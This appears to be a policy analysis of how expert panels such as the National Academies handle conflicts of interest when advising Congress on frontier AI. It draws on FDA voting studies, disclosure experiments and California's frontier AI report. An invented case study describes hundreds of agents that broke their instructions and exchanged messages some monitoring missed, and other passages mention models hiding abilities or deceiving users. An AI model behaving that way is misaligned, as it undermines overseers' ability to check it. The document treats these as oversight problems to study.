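A panel can instead question company staff and then ask them to leave. The AI and work committee heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google in 2022, according to the National Academies' list of presentations. The life-sciences committee heard from John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and from Horvitz, this time as a witness rather than an author.

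Witnesses, like the people POST interviews, have no say over the conclusions. If the meeting is public, rivals and critics can also point out the witnesses' mistakes.

The main drawback is that the panel gets little time with the expert. Clark shared a two-hour meeting with two other speakers, so he had at most 40 minutes, including questions. Manyika's meeting was the same length and had four speakers. The National Academies' list of events shows that the committee then held five closed meetings between March and October 2023 to discuss and draft the report. Its list of presentations shows no more outside speakers, although GPT-4 came into wide use during those months.

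A committee could get much more from witnesses by inviting them twice, first when it is learning about the subject and again when it knows what it wants to say. It could also send written questions and publish the answers. The more serious objection to relying on witnesses is that they can leave things out. An engineer who describes ten successful safety tests may not mention two that failed, and the committee can't ask about failures it doesn't know about.

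### Using them as reviewers

Company staff can correct a draft without voting on it, as Clark did for the AI and work report. The life-sciences report had nine reviewers, none listed as working for a frontier developer. A reviewer from OpenAI or Anthropic might have asked why a study of AI and biological risk left out their models, though by the review stage it would have been too late to change the scope.

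Because the Academies keep review comments secret, outsiders would not know if a company's reviewer had pressed for gentler wording. The Academies could publish the comments of any reviewer who works for an affected company, along with the committee's replies. Publication would make some company reviewers less frank, but it would also make them less likely to lobby.

RAND, an American think tank, asked the reviewers of its 2026 paper *AI Security Priorities*, who knew about the authors' conflicts of interest, whether those interests had shaped the recommendations. If an author advised a company that sells secure computer chips, for example, a reviewer who knew this could check whether the paper applies a lower standard of evidence to secure chips than to other measures.

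Asking reviewers RAND's question is a good idea and takes almost no effort. Most readers of a disclosure can't tell whether an interest has influenced a technical argument, but an expert reviewer sometimes can. Reviewers will be worse at noticing options a report leaves out, and they may have interests of their own. The Academies could add RAND's question to their review instructions and ask reviewers which options are missing.

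### Recusal, divestment and waiting periods

Recusal works well when a group makes separate decisions. The Academies' Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, which was involved in both AI studies, had members from Microsoft Research and Nvidia. If the board were discussing a study of AI chips, the Nvidia member could leave the room for that item.

The chapters of a report are harder to separate. Boyle could have stayed out of the life-sciences committee's recommendations on data partnerships. But those recommendations relied on an earlier finding that poor data were holding back AI in biology, so he would have had to stay out of that discussion too. The committee would then have lost much of the expertise it had appointed him for. Recusal makes sense if the conflict affects one small part of a study, and the report should say which parts each member was recused from.

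Divestment, or selling the shares that cause a conflict, could make some professors and former employees eligible, but not current employees, who would still work for a developer. It can also be expensive. Federal officials who have to sell shares can often postpone the tax on their gains, but the Academies' volunteers can't. A researcher with $2 million of Anthropic shares might face a large tax bill and lose any future gains in exchange for an unpaid committee position. Few people would agree to this, so divestment is mainly useful for those with small holdings.

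A panel could also appoint former staff after a waiting period. The Academies don't require one, but they do ask candidates to disclose jobs from the past five years. A five-year wait would be far too long for frontier AI, since someone who left OpenAI in 2021 left before ChatGPT existed. One year seems about right. The expert would know little about the newest models but would still know how the company runs its tests, what records it keeps and how managers react to bad results.

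A waiting period doesn't remove every source of bias. Former employees may still have friends at the company, or a grudge against it. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent them from telling the committee what they know.

### Adding critics or competitors

The Academies could also balance a committee by appointing a critic of AI companies alongside someone who works for one. The life-sciences committee did something similar with its witnesses. It heard from Jumper and Horvitz, but also from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about catastrophic risks.

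Critics are good at challenging assumptions. If an engineer called a 1% failure rate acceptable, a critic would ask who had decided that. But critics usually can't dispute the 1% figure itself, because they haven't seen the data. Appointing equal numbers of critics and employees could also turn a committee into a negotiation, with the two sides trading sentences in the report.

An engineer from a competing developer is better placed to challenge technical claims. Someone who runs similar tests at Google DeepMind would probably notice if an Anthropic employee described an easy test as a hard one. Competitors are less useful on regulation, where they may all want to avoid the same costs. A committee should therefore ask a rival to check a company's engineering claims and a critic to check its policy claims.

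### Giving independent members access to company data

None of these options guarantees that a panel will see a developer's records. An employee who joins a committee still has a duty of confidentiality to the company. Howard could offer the life-sciences committee experience of testing models, but presumably couldn't share unpublished results from Google DeepMind.

A panel could instead send members with no company ties to examine the records. The US Census Bureau does something similar with confidential business data. Approved researchers work in secure facilities, and officials check their results before release to make sure they don't reveal information about any particular company.

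For an AI study, three committee members and one peer reviewer might sign confidentiality agreements and examine a developer's logs. They would choose which records to look at. The developer could ask them to leave out a trade secret, but couldn't change a conclusion. An independent lawyer could settle disagreements, and the report could state how much had been removed. Including a peer reviewer would fix a weakness in METR's assessment of Anthropic, where outsiders couldn't check the evidence behind some conclusions.

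This access would take a lot of work to arrange and use. Lawyers could spend months on the agreements, and the members would need enough time and technical skill to use the access. The developer could also refuse. Congress could make refusal less likely by writing a duty to cooperate into the law that commissions the study. It did this for federal officials in the nuclear war study, but private companies would probably resist more.

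### What auditing rules could add

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Governments and professional bodies have responded with rules that an AI panel could adopt.

The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client. If a client of public importance provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm has to take precautions, including having an outside accountant review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm usually has to give up the client.

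A limit based on dependence would also make more sense for unrestricted research grants, which the Academies currently ignore. A laboratory with a budget of $10 million could manage without a developer's $500,000 grant, but one with a budget of $600,000 would probably have to dismiss most of its staff if it lost the same grant. The Academies could treat a grant as a conflict when it exceeds 15% of the laboratory's income.

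They would have to apply the limit to the laboratory rather than the university. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, an energy company that collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office that did the work. Similarly, a Stanford professor could depend on a grant that is trivial to the university.

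Auditing also has cooling-off periods. American law bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at that firm within the past year. Unlike a waiting period for former employees, which deals with past jobs, this rule discourages auditors from being lenient in the hope of a future one. An AI panel could ask its members to promise not to work for an affected developer for a year after the report. The promise would be hard to enforce and might put off younger researchers, but the Academies could at least publish the names of those who broke it.

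Public registers are easier to copy. Since 2017, the US audit regulator has published the name of the partner who led each audit of a listed company. A similar register for AI could list experts' jobs, grants, consulting and special access to models, with dates. The Academies, GAO and the International AI Safety Report could share it, so each expert would fill in only one form. Journalists could check it for mistakes. Some researchers would dislike having their finances online, so the register could give ranges instead of exact sums.

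Not all of these rules fit AI. A limit on revenue from developers wouldn't affect METR, for example, because it depends on them for access, not fees. A register could record that dependence even though nobody can express it as a percentage.

### Could a research conference build consensus?

Bommasani's proposal for building scientific consensus on AI policy would involve many more experts. He wants NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to lead the work because he thinks it has the standing and the alternatives are weaker. He recommends starting with small pilots.

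Bommasani expects two objections. One is that AI researchers disagree too much, but the IPCC has built consensus despite disputes. The other is that a research conference should stay out of policy. He answers that governments are making AI policy anyway, and would make it better if they knew what scientists agreed on.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem. Many people who publish at NeurIPS work for technology companies, and the same companies sponsor the conference. Having thousands of participants would limit the influence of any one employer, but not the influence of an interest that all the participants share. If Congress asked whether to slow down AI research, a conference of AI researchers would be unlikely to give a neutral answer, because the decision would affect their own work.

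NeurIPS would be more useful on a technical question, such as whether a particular test can detect a model that is hiding its abilities. Plenty of university researchers could answer such a question, and the organisers could report their views separately from those of company staff. But a conference has no special access to what happens inside developers, so it couldn't replace a panel that has that access.

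### An invented study of loss of control

Suppose Congress asks the Academies how reliably frontier developers can detect AI agents that break their instructions during internal tests. Northlake, the invented developer, has recently had an incident in which hundreds of agents exchanged 100,000 messages. The Academies are considering four invented people:

- Ruth Adeyemi runs Northlake's monitoring of agents and owns $3 million of its shares.
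- Leo Park left her team 14 months ago and has $40,000 of shares.
- Hannah Weiss is a professor of computer security with no company ties.
- Omar Haddad works for a group that wants to halt frontier AI.

| Option | Who gets a seat | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint with disclosure | Adeyemi, as an unavoidable conflict | The committee gets her judgement throughout, but not Northlake's confidential records |
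| Witness | Adeyemi doesn't | She explains the monitoring and answers questions |
| Reviewer | Adeyemi doesn't | She corrects errors in the draft, too late to add much |
| Recusal | Adeyemi, for part of the study | The committee loses her help on monitoring, which is most of the subject |
| Divestment | Park, if Northlake lets him sell | The committee learns how the monitoring worked 14 months ago |
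| One-year waiting period | Park is eligible, but only if he also sells | The same |
| Balance | Haddad, if he is open to changing his mind | The committee gets harder questions but no new records |
| Secure access | Weiss and two others without ties | They can read the messages and see which ones Northlake's monitoring missed |

The best committee would include Weiss and Park, but Park would have to sell his shares first. Adeyemi would appear twice as a witness, and an engineer from a rival developer would review the technical chapters. Haddad could also be a witness. He would be a reasonable choice for the committee if he were willing to change his mind, but this question is mostly about engineering, and another security expert would contribute more.

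Weiss's team couldn't read all 100,000 messages. Three people reading 200 a day each would need more than 160 working days. They could read a random sample of 400 in less than a day and estimate what share of the messages broke the rules, to within about five percentage points. But if only one message in 1,000 showed agents planning an attack, a sample of that size would miss all of them about two times in three. The team would therefore also need to search for suspicious messages. Park's experience would help most here, because he would know how Northlake's agents usually communicate and what its monitoring tended to miss.

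If Northlake refused to share the messages, appointing Adeyemi after all would do little to help the committee, since she couldn't reveal them without Northlake's permission. The committee should instead report the refusal and say that it could not determine how well Northlake's monitoring worked. Congress could then decide whether to demand the records itself.

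## Do conflicts of interest change expert advice, and do disclosure and exclusion help?

The best evidence on these questions comes from medicine and biotechnology. Nobody seems to have tested whether company ties change the advice of expert panels on AI, which would be difficult because a National Academies committee publishes one agreed text and keeps its discussions private. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on new drugs, and researchers have compared thousands of those votes with the voters' financial ties.

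The Academies' own disputes are less useful for measuring bias, but they help explain how the current rules developed.

### Disputes over Academies committees

In 1980, the Academies' Food and Nutrition Board advised that Americans of normal weight didn't need to eat less cholesterol or saturated fat. Reporters then discovered that three members of the committee were food company officials and two others had consulted for egg producers, as Goozner and Maudlin (2006) recount in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*. The Academies then overhauled the board. The ties looked bad but didn't prove the advice wrong. In 2015, the federal dietary guidelines dropped their numerical limit on cholesterol but kept the one on saturated fat.

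Goozner and Maudlin worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health campaign group. They searched public sources for the financial ties of 320 people on 21 Academies committees, going back five years. At least 56 people, or 18%, had ties to a company or industry with a stake in their committee's work, and the Academies had disclosed fewer than half of these ties on their website. Goozner and Maudlin didn't choose the committees at random, and most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where industry ties may be unusually common. But they couldn't see the members' confidential forms, so they may have missed some ties. The group's director, Michael Jacobson, conceded in the preface that nobody could know whether committees without conflicts would have given better advice.

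One of their cases concerned perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient that can contaminate water. Campaigners objected to a committee member, Richard Bull, and the Academies answered that Bull's work for the industry had ended. Then a group representing perchlorate users publicised a report that called trace amounts harmless. Military contractors had commissioned the report, and Bull had co-written it. The Academies forced Bull to resign. Their staff relied on what members disclosed and did no background checks.

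Goozner and Maudlin wanted the Academies to treat any relevant tie from the past five years as a conflict. The Academies adopted a five-year period in 2021, but only for disclosure.

Two later reports drew complaints about what they disclosed to readers. In 2011, while opioid abuse was rising, the Academies' Institute of Medicine argued for wider access to pain relief. According to POGO, nine of the 19 committee members had financial ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study.

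The other report, published in 2016, largely cleared genetically engineered crops of causing harm. It stated that the Academies had found no conflicts among the committee's 20 members. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, checked this by reading the members' CVs, news stories and the disclosures in their journal articles, and by searching for patents and research partnerships from 2012 to 2016. They counted shares, patents, research funding, consulting, jobs and advisory board seats, regardless of value.

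Six of the 20 members had at least one tie. Of those six, five had research money from companies and five had patents or patent applications. Krimsky and Schwab found no members with shares, consulting work or company jobs, but every tie they found was to an interest that favoured the crops. They thought most of the ties met the Academies' own definition of a conflict.

The National Academies (2017) replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that it was "unfair and disingenuous" to apply a different definition. They also pointed out that the committee had published the funding sources of hundreds of the studies it cited. This was a fair answer to the charge of breaking the rules, but it didn't answer the criticism that the rules were too weak. Schwab had a bias in the Academies' sense, because he worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that had objected to the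 committee in 2014, but anyone can look up the patents.

The Academies changed their position within two months. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that they agreed to name members with conflicts in their reports and in the drafts sent to peer reviewers, and to make staff follow the same disclosure rules as committee members. In a letter that the Genetic Literacy Project republished, the crops committee disputed the article's premise that complaints about its members had prompted the changes.

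The dispute also shows that the share of experts counted as having a conflict depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. The Academies told the Chronicle that 14 of the roughly 5,500 experts they used in 2016 had a relevant conflict, or about one in 400. Goozner and Maudlin's figure was nearly one in five, and Krimsky and Schwab's was nearly one in three. Differences in the committees covered can't explain most of the gap.

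In 2017, the Academies were also reconsidering whether to consider past ties and how large a financial interest had to be to count, as Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. Krimsky and Schwab had wanted them to abolish the $10,000 minimum for investments. The 2021 policy raised it to $15,000.

A few months before that policy came out, another committee reported on drug companies that sell injected drugs in vials larger than patients need. Congress had asked whether the companies should repay the cost of the wasted medicine, and the committee recommended against requiring it. POGO found that at least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report didn't mention. One of them, Anupam Jena, was an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while serving on the committee. Two other members had conflicts that the Academies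 had declared unavoidable. This account comes from a critic, and some of the ties had ended, but readers couldn't tell which were current because the report didn't mention them.

The 2021 policy would require the Academies to publish many such ties. POGO thought the policy was too weak and wanted any relevant tie from the past ten years to disqualify an expert. POGO also wanted experts who receive fees through a consultancy to name the companies behind them, and witnesses to disclose their interests. The last two proposals would take little effort and would suit AI, where company money can reach experts through consultancies and nonprofits.

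### Votes on new drugs

Before an FDA committee discusses a drug, an official reads out the members' declared ties to the drug's maker and its competitors. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) compared these declarations with votes, using transcripts of 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure, but the results were not favorable to the group's case.

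At 73% of the meetings, at least one expert declared a tie. Members with any tie were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. When the researchers recalculated the votes without the members who had ties, the result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, and stayed the same at four. But the committee's overall recommendation never changed.

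Suppose two members of a 12-person committee have conflicts of interest that make each of them ten percentage points more likely to vote yes. On average, this adds 0.2 of a yes vote, which can change the outcome only when the committee is almost evenly split.

Excluding members with conflicts can change a committee's recommendation, though. In 2005, outside the study's dates, a committee considered three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that had raised fears about heart attacks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for everyone else. Without those members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times, in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, that it was wrong to accept conflicts just because they didn't change the outcome, since no court would do so with a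 jury.

Unexpectedly, members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug, while ties to its maker had no clear effect. The analysis of ties to the maker covered only 11 meetings, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Lurie and colleagues also suggested that the FDA might already have removed people with the most serious ties to the maker, or that experts who work with any drug company tend to favour the industry as a whole.

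Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times as high as members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with ties only to that company would have about a 60% chance. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors didn't vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

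The type of tie also mattered. Sitting on an advisory board for only that company multiplied the odds by about five, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Advisory board seats weren't among the most common ties, so this estimate is probably based on few people. Owning part of the company also had a significant effect, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*

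These studies can't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite an expert onto its board because the expert already likes its drug. Either way, a committee with many such experts will favour the company. But if the opinion came first, making the expert leave the company's board won't help.

Other studies have found less evidence of an effect. A 2009 study by the consultancy Eastern Research Group, commissioned by the FDA, extended Lurie's analysis to medical devices and biological products and found no statistically significant link between conflicts and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite tendency under a broader one. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration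 Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence as a whole suggests that most ties have little or no effect, but that an exclusive stake in one company can have a large one.

The evidence on people who speak at the meetings is much more consistent. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of supporting the drug were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties as for other speakers. Some of this difference is probably due to selection, because a company will pay the travel costs of patients its drug has helped. AI panels should expect a similar pattern among company witnesses.

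### Ties to one company or several

Pham-Kanter offered Relias Media two explanations for why an expert with five corporate clients could be less biased than an expert with one. The first is that an expert with several clients depends less on any one of them. The second is that experts whom many companies want may differ from other experts, for example because they know more or are more sceptical.

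Competition between an expert's clients could also matter. If an expert advises two companies that sell rival heart drugs, approving one company's drug may hurt the other, in which case the expert's interests partly cancel out.

This matters for AI because a panel's question may not set developers against one another. Suppose an expert consults for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a committee is judging whose model is better at resisting misuse, the two ties pull the expert in opposite directions. If it is deciding whether every frontier developer should need a licence, both clients would have to pay for one, so the ties could reinforce each other. The finding about multiple ties therefore offers little reassurance about advice on regulation, which is what Congress usually asks for.

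Pham-Kanter also warned that experts might collect extra ties to look impartial. A panel would encourage this if it treated an expert with three consulting contracts as safer than an expert with one.

### When disclosure helps

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets an organisation keep an expert who has a conflict, but it works only if people use the information well.

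In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure helps by asking volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The volunteers saw the jar only briefly, but received suggestions from advisers who had had a better look. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisers in the second group had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated even more. The volunteers discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

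For example, suppose an adviser exaggerates by $4 without disclosing a conflict, but by $8 after disclosing it. If the disclosure makes the listener subtract only an extra $2, the listener's estimate ends up $2 higher than it would have been without disclosure.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that found two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers expected people to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. Others felt that exaggerating was more acceptable once they had given a warning. The researchers also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy.

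Disclosure does help in some experiments, and critics of the early results argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms restrain advisers in real life. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has a stake in defending his earlier work, but the reply fits AI well, because an engineer who sincerely believes in the employer's safety tests isn't lying and won't appear to be.

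Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make advice worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. Experts on AI panels have reputations too, but a legislator may wait years to learn whether their advice about a rare disaster was good.

In the most encouraging experiments, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and many refused it if they knew they would have to disclose it. This suggests disclosure is more useful before an appointment than in the appendix of a finished report. An AI researcher who knows a consulting contract will appear beside their name on the Academies' website might end the contract. If they kept it, the staff would still have time to find someone else.

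Disclosure may help legislators even less than it helped the volunteers in the coin experiments, who knew that the adviser wanted a high number and could subtract something from the adviser's figure. A congressional aide who reads that an author works for Microsoft can't make a similar correction to a paragraph about cybersecurity, which is another reason to ask expert reviewers about authors' interests, as RAND did. None of these experiments tested committees whose members argue over a text for months, so the size of any harm or benefit in such committees is unknown.

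### What exclusion costs

The usual argument against excluding experts with conflicts is that companies hire the best people. The FDA commissioned a study of this in 2007. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, by Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, scored the expertise of 124 committee members from 0 to 1, using their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who had needed a waiver because of a financial conflict averaged 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the rest.

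The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 members who had waivers. They found 70 candidates who scored at least as high as the average member with a waiver, but journal disclosures suggested that many of them would need waivers too. The researchers called the chances of assembling a conflict-free panel "speculative" and warned of extra costs and delays.

That conclusion was probably too pessimistic. The study did not involve asking the 70 candidates about their interests or availability. According to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007), several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts. The expertise score was also crude, since a famous cardiologist may know less about a particular drug than a younger colleague.

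FDA staff and former committee members told GAO auditors that the agency and the industry wanted the same experts. But the FDA recruited largely by word of mouth, and GAO thought in 2008 that a wider search might have made recruiting easier.

The shortage also varied by field. In Lurie's data, members had conflicts 10% of the time on the reproductive health committee and 51% of the time on the anaesthetics committee. The rate was 20% or less on seven of the 16 committees.

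In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, which kept many experts with conflicts off its committees. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that they voted for approval more often, presumably the opposite of what supporters of stricter committees had wanted. Less expert members may have been slower to spot weaknesses in a company's data, but the drugs under review or other factors could also have changed over the same period.

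Congress removed the cap in 2012, but the FDA still grants few waivers. From 2015 to 2024, the number of waivers each year was less than 4% of the number of meeting participants, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Of 496 invitations to recent meetings of the committees that review opioids, 15 ended in recusal and one in a waiver. The committee on cancer drugs needed 24 waivers in about six years, while nine other drug committees needed none. An agency can therefore fill most of its panels without conflicted experts, but a few specialties are hard to staff.

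This supports the Academies' existing rule of excluding people with conflicts by default and allowing exceptions for scarce expertise. In AI, expertise in training the largest models is probably scarce, while expertise in designing safety tests is not.

### What carries over to AI

The FDA studies probably understate how much some AI experts' interests could matter. In the 2007 study, the median financial interest among members with waivers was $14,500. An early employee of a frontier developer could own shares worth $2 million, about 140 times as much. The study found no link between the size of a member's interest and their expertise, but nobody has measured how a holding that large affects advice. An ownership interest in a single company was also one of the ties Pham-Kanter found most strongly associated with votes.

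The small number of developers makes it harder to balance an advisory body. An expert who has worked on one company's heart drug can often advise on another company's cancer drug without a conflict, but an Anthropic employee has a stake in nearly any rule on frontier AI.

The direction of the bias is also less clear for AI than for drugs. A drug company wants the committee to vote yes, so its consultants might lean that way. Some frontier developers warn that their own products are dangerous, either out of sincere concern or because costly rules would keep out smaller rivals. But these developers could also lose a great deal if a panel judged their latest model too dangerous to release.

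| Claim in a draft report | Why a developer's employee might favour it | Why they might resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models could soon help a novice make a pathogen | It makes the models seem powerful and supports rules that rivals can't afford | It could delay the company's next release |
| Models that anyone can download are the greatest danger | The rules would mostly affect competitors | The company may release such models itself |
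| The company's own safety tests are reliable | It makes a release easier to defend | The safety team may want a larger budget |

A reviewer should therefore ask who would gain from each important claim, but not assume that company experts always play down risk. Anthropic, for example, called for a slowdown but also, in METR's judgement, understated its own acceleration.

People outside the companies can have conflicts of interest too. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the agency has paid less attention to their ties to groups funded by drug companies. An AI panel could make the same mistake with a nonprofit that receives money or computing credits from a developer. A group that raises money by warning about AI also has a reason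 to favour alarming findings, though no study seems to have measured the effect.

AI panels could collect better evidence themselves. Before discussions begin and again at the end, each member could privately answer a few questions, such as how likely current tests are to catch a model deceiving its users. The Academies could publish the answers without names, grouped by whether the members had company ties.

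A single committee has too few members to show whether conflicts of interest change advice by comparing members with and without ties. To reliably detect a shift from 50% to 60%, like the one in Pham-Kanter's data, researchers would need yes-or-no answers from about 390 people with ties and 390 without. That would take roughly 70 committees the size of the two that studied AI. Detecting an effect as large as the one for advisory board members would take only about 30 people in each group, or perhaps six committees.

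## Do legislators use expert reports on AI?

A legislator can use an expert report to make a decision, understand a problem, or defend a position they already hold. Political scientists call these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Suppose a panel concludes that no current test can reliably detect an AI model that is hiding its abilities. One senator might amend a bill so that it no longer relies on such tests. Another might vote as planned but start asking companies different questions. A third, who already wanted to ban superintelligence, might quote the finding in a speech.

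Politicians often use experts to support positions they already hold. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Sanders already supported a ban, but some of his colleagues might need persuading. These endorsements are more credible than most because the bill would hurt the endorsers' employers.

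### How to measure use

A report's effect on decisions is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what the legislature would have done without it. Researchers could in principle brief a random half of the members and compare their votes with those of the rest, but the unbriefed members could still learn what the report says from colleagues or by reading the published version. Researchers therefore usually have to compare drafts of a bill from before and after the report and interview the drafters.

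Changes in understanding are easier to measure. Researchers could ask members and their staff the same factual questions before and after a briefing. They can also track how policymakers talk. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) examined who influences the way policymakers discuss AI, and found that the public influenced it only when the public was discussing AI's economic side.

Dates can help identify symbolic use. If a senator announced a position in May and the report came out in June, the report can't have caused it. Researchers could also check whether the senator ever cites reports that disagree with that position. Counting citations alone isn't enough, because a citation could reflect any of the three uses.

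### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

The best evidence on AI comes from a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the United States. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of technological competition or as an ethical issue. According to The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

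Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. They concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures, which generally have longer sessions, better pay and more staff.

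These percentages are relative to the control group. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had clicked, about 64 would have done so after receiving expert information and 67 after a story. Most offices in all three groups would not have clicked.

Because Schiff and Schiff assigned the messages at random, their experiment is good evidence that content affects whether an office takes an interest. A click shows that someone in the office, often an aide, wanted to know more. Opening an email is weaker evidence of interest, since people open many messages only to delete them. Neither shows that the legislator read the material, believed it or voted differently.

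The result doesn't mean panels should replace evidence with stories. A report on loss of control could open with the Hugging Face attack and then explain how rare or common such incidents are. Without that explanation, a vivid case could mislead legislators about the size of the risk.

Experts also compete with other influences. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) found that state legislators respond to local constituents and national politicians when choosing which issues to work on. Evidence can also reach legislators through colleagues with scientific training. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) notes that these legislators often promote evidence-based policies and that their colleagues trust them for scientific information.

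In Congress, the first person to read an expert report is often an aide with little time and vague instructions. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff increasingly come to him and say, "my boss wants to do something on AI." An aide in that position might learn more from a two-page summary and a phone call than from a 200-page report. The foundation trains staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco.

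### Evidence from the British Parliament

Research on the British Parliament suggests the same. Caroline Kenny and colleagues surveyed and interviewed MPs, peers and parliamentary staff for *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), which POST published. Respondents wanted research that was credible, easy to understand, relevant to their current work and timely. But they may have overstated their use of research, since few MPs would admit to ignoring it.

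Meghan Benton and Meg Russell measured influence more directly, by following the recommendations of seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of them. The recommendations came from MPs who had heard expert witnesses, not from expert panels. The figure is also hard to interpret, because it can include recommendations the government already planned to carry out, and it leaves out cases where ministers improved a policy because they expected a committee to examine it.

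### California's expert report

California is the clearest case of a law following an expert report on frontier AI. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Another 20 people contributed, nearly all from the same three institutions. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer led the writing.

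The front matter of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives contributors' institutions "for identification purposes only" and lists no financial interests. It lists Li only under Stanford and Ion Stoica, a reviewer, only under Berkeley, although the dispute over evidence-based policy had already drawn attention to the companies they co-founded, World Labs and Databricks. Under the National Academies' rules, Li's stake would have been a conflict only if the report could directly and predictably affect World Labs. That effect is doubtful because the company was far smaller than the developers frontier AI laws usually cover, but the working group should have disclosed these interests so readers could judge for themselves.

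Li had written an op-ed against SB 1047 before Newsom asked her to help design its replacement. She, Bommasani and Percy Liang had also signed the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy. The 24 outside reviewers provided some balance, since Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had both supported the bill. None of the reviewers was listed as working for a frontier developer.

The working group published a draft on March 18, 2025, with a feedback form that also asked respondents about themselves. *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) reported that the final version came out 13 weeks later. The final version included a section summarising the criticism and the changes the working group had made. The Academies, by contrast, invite comments on a committee's members but keep its drafts secret. A body that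 invited comments on both its members and its drafts would give outsiders a chance to catch undisclosed ties and weak arguments.

The working group also used those 13 weeks to update its evidence. It added that there was more reason than when it wrote the draft to think that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons, citing the developers' safety documents from April and May.

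### What the working group recommended

The working group said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill. It offered eight principles, which it summed up as "trust but verify". Its most concrete advice was about getting information from developers. It said they should publish more about their safety practices and testing, and that the law should protect employees who report dangers and outsiders who test models in good faith.

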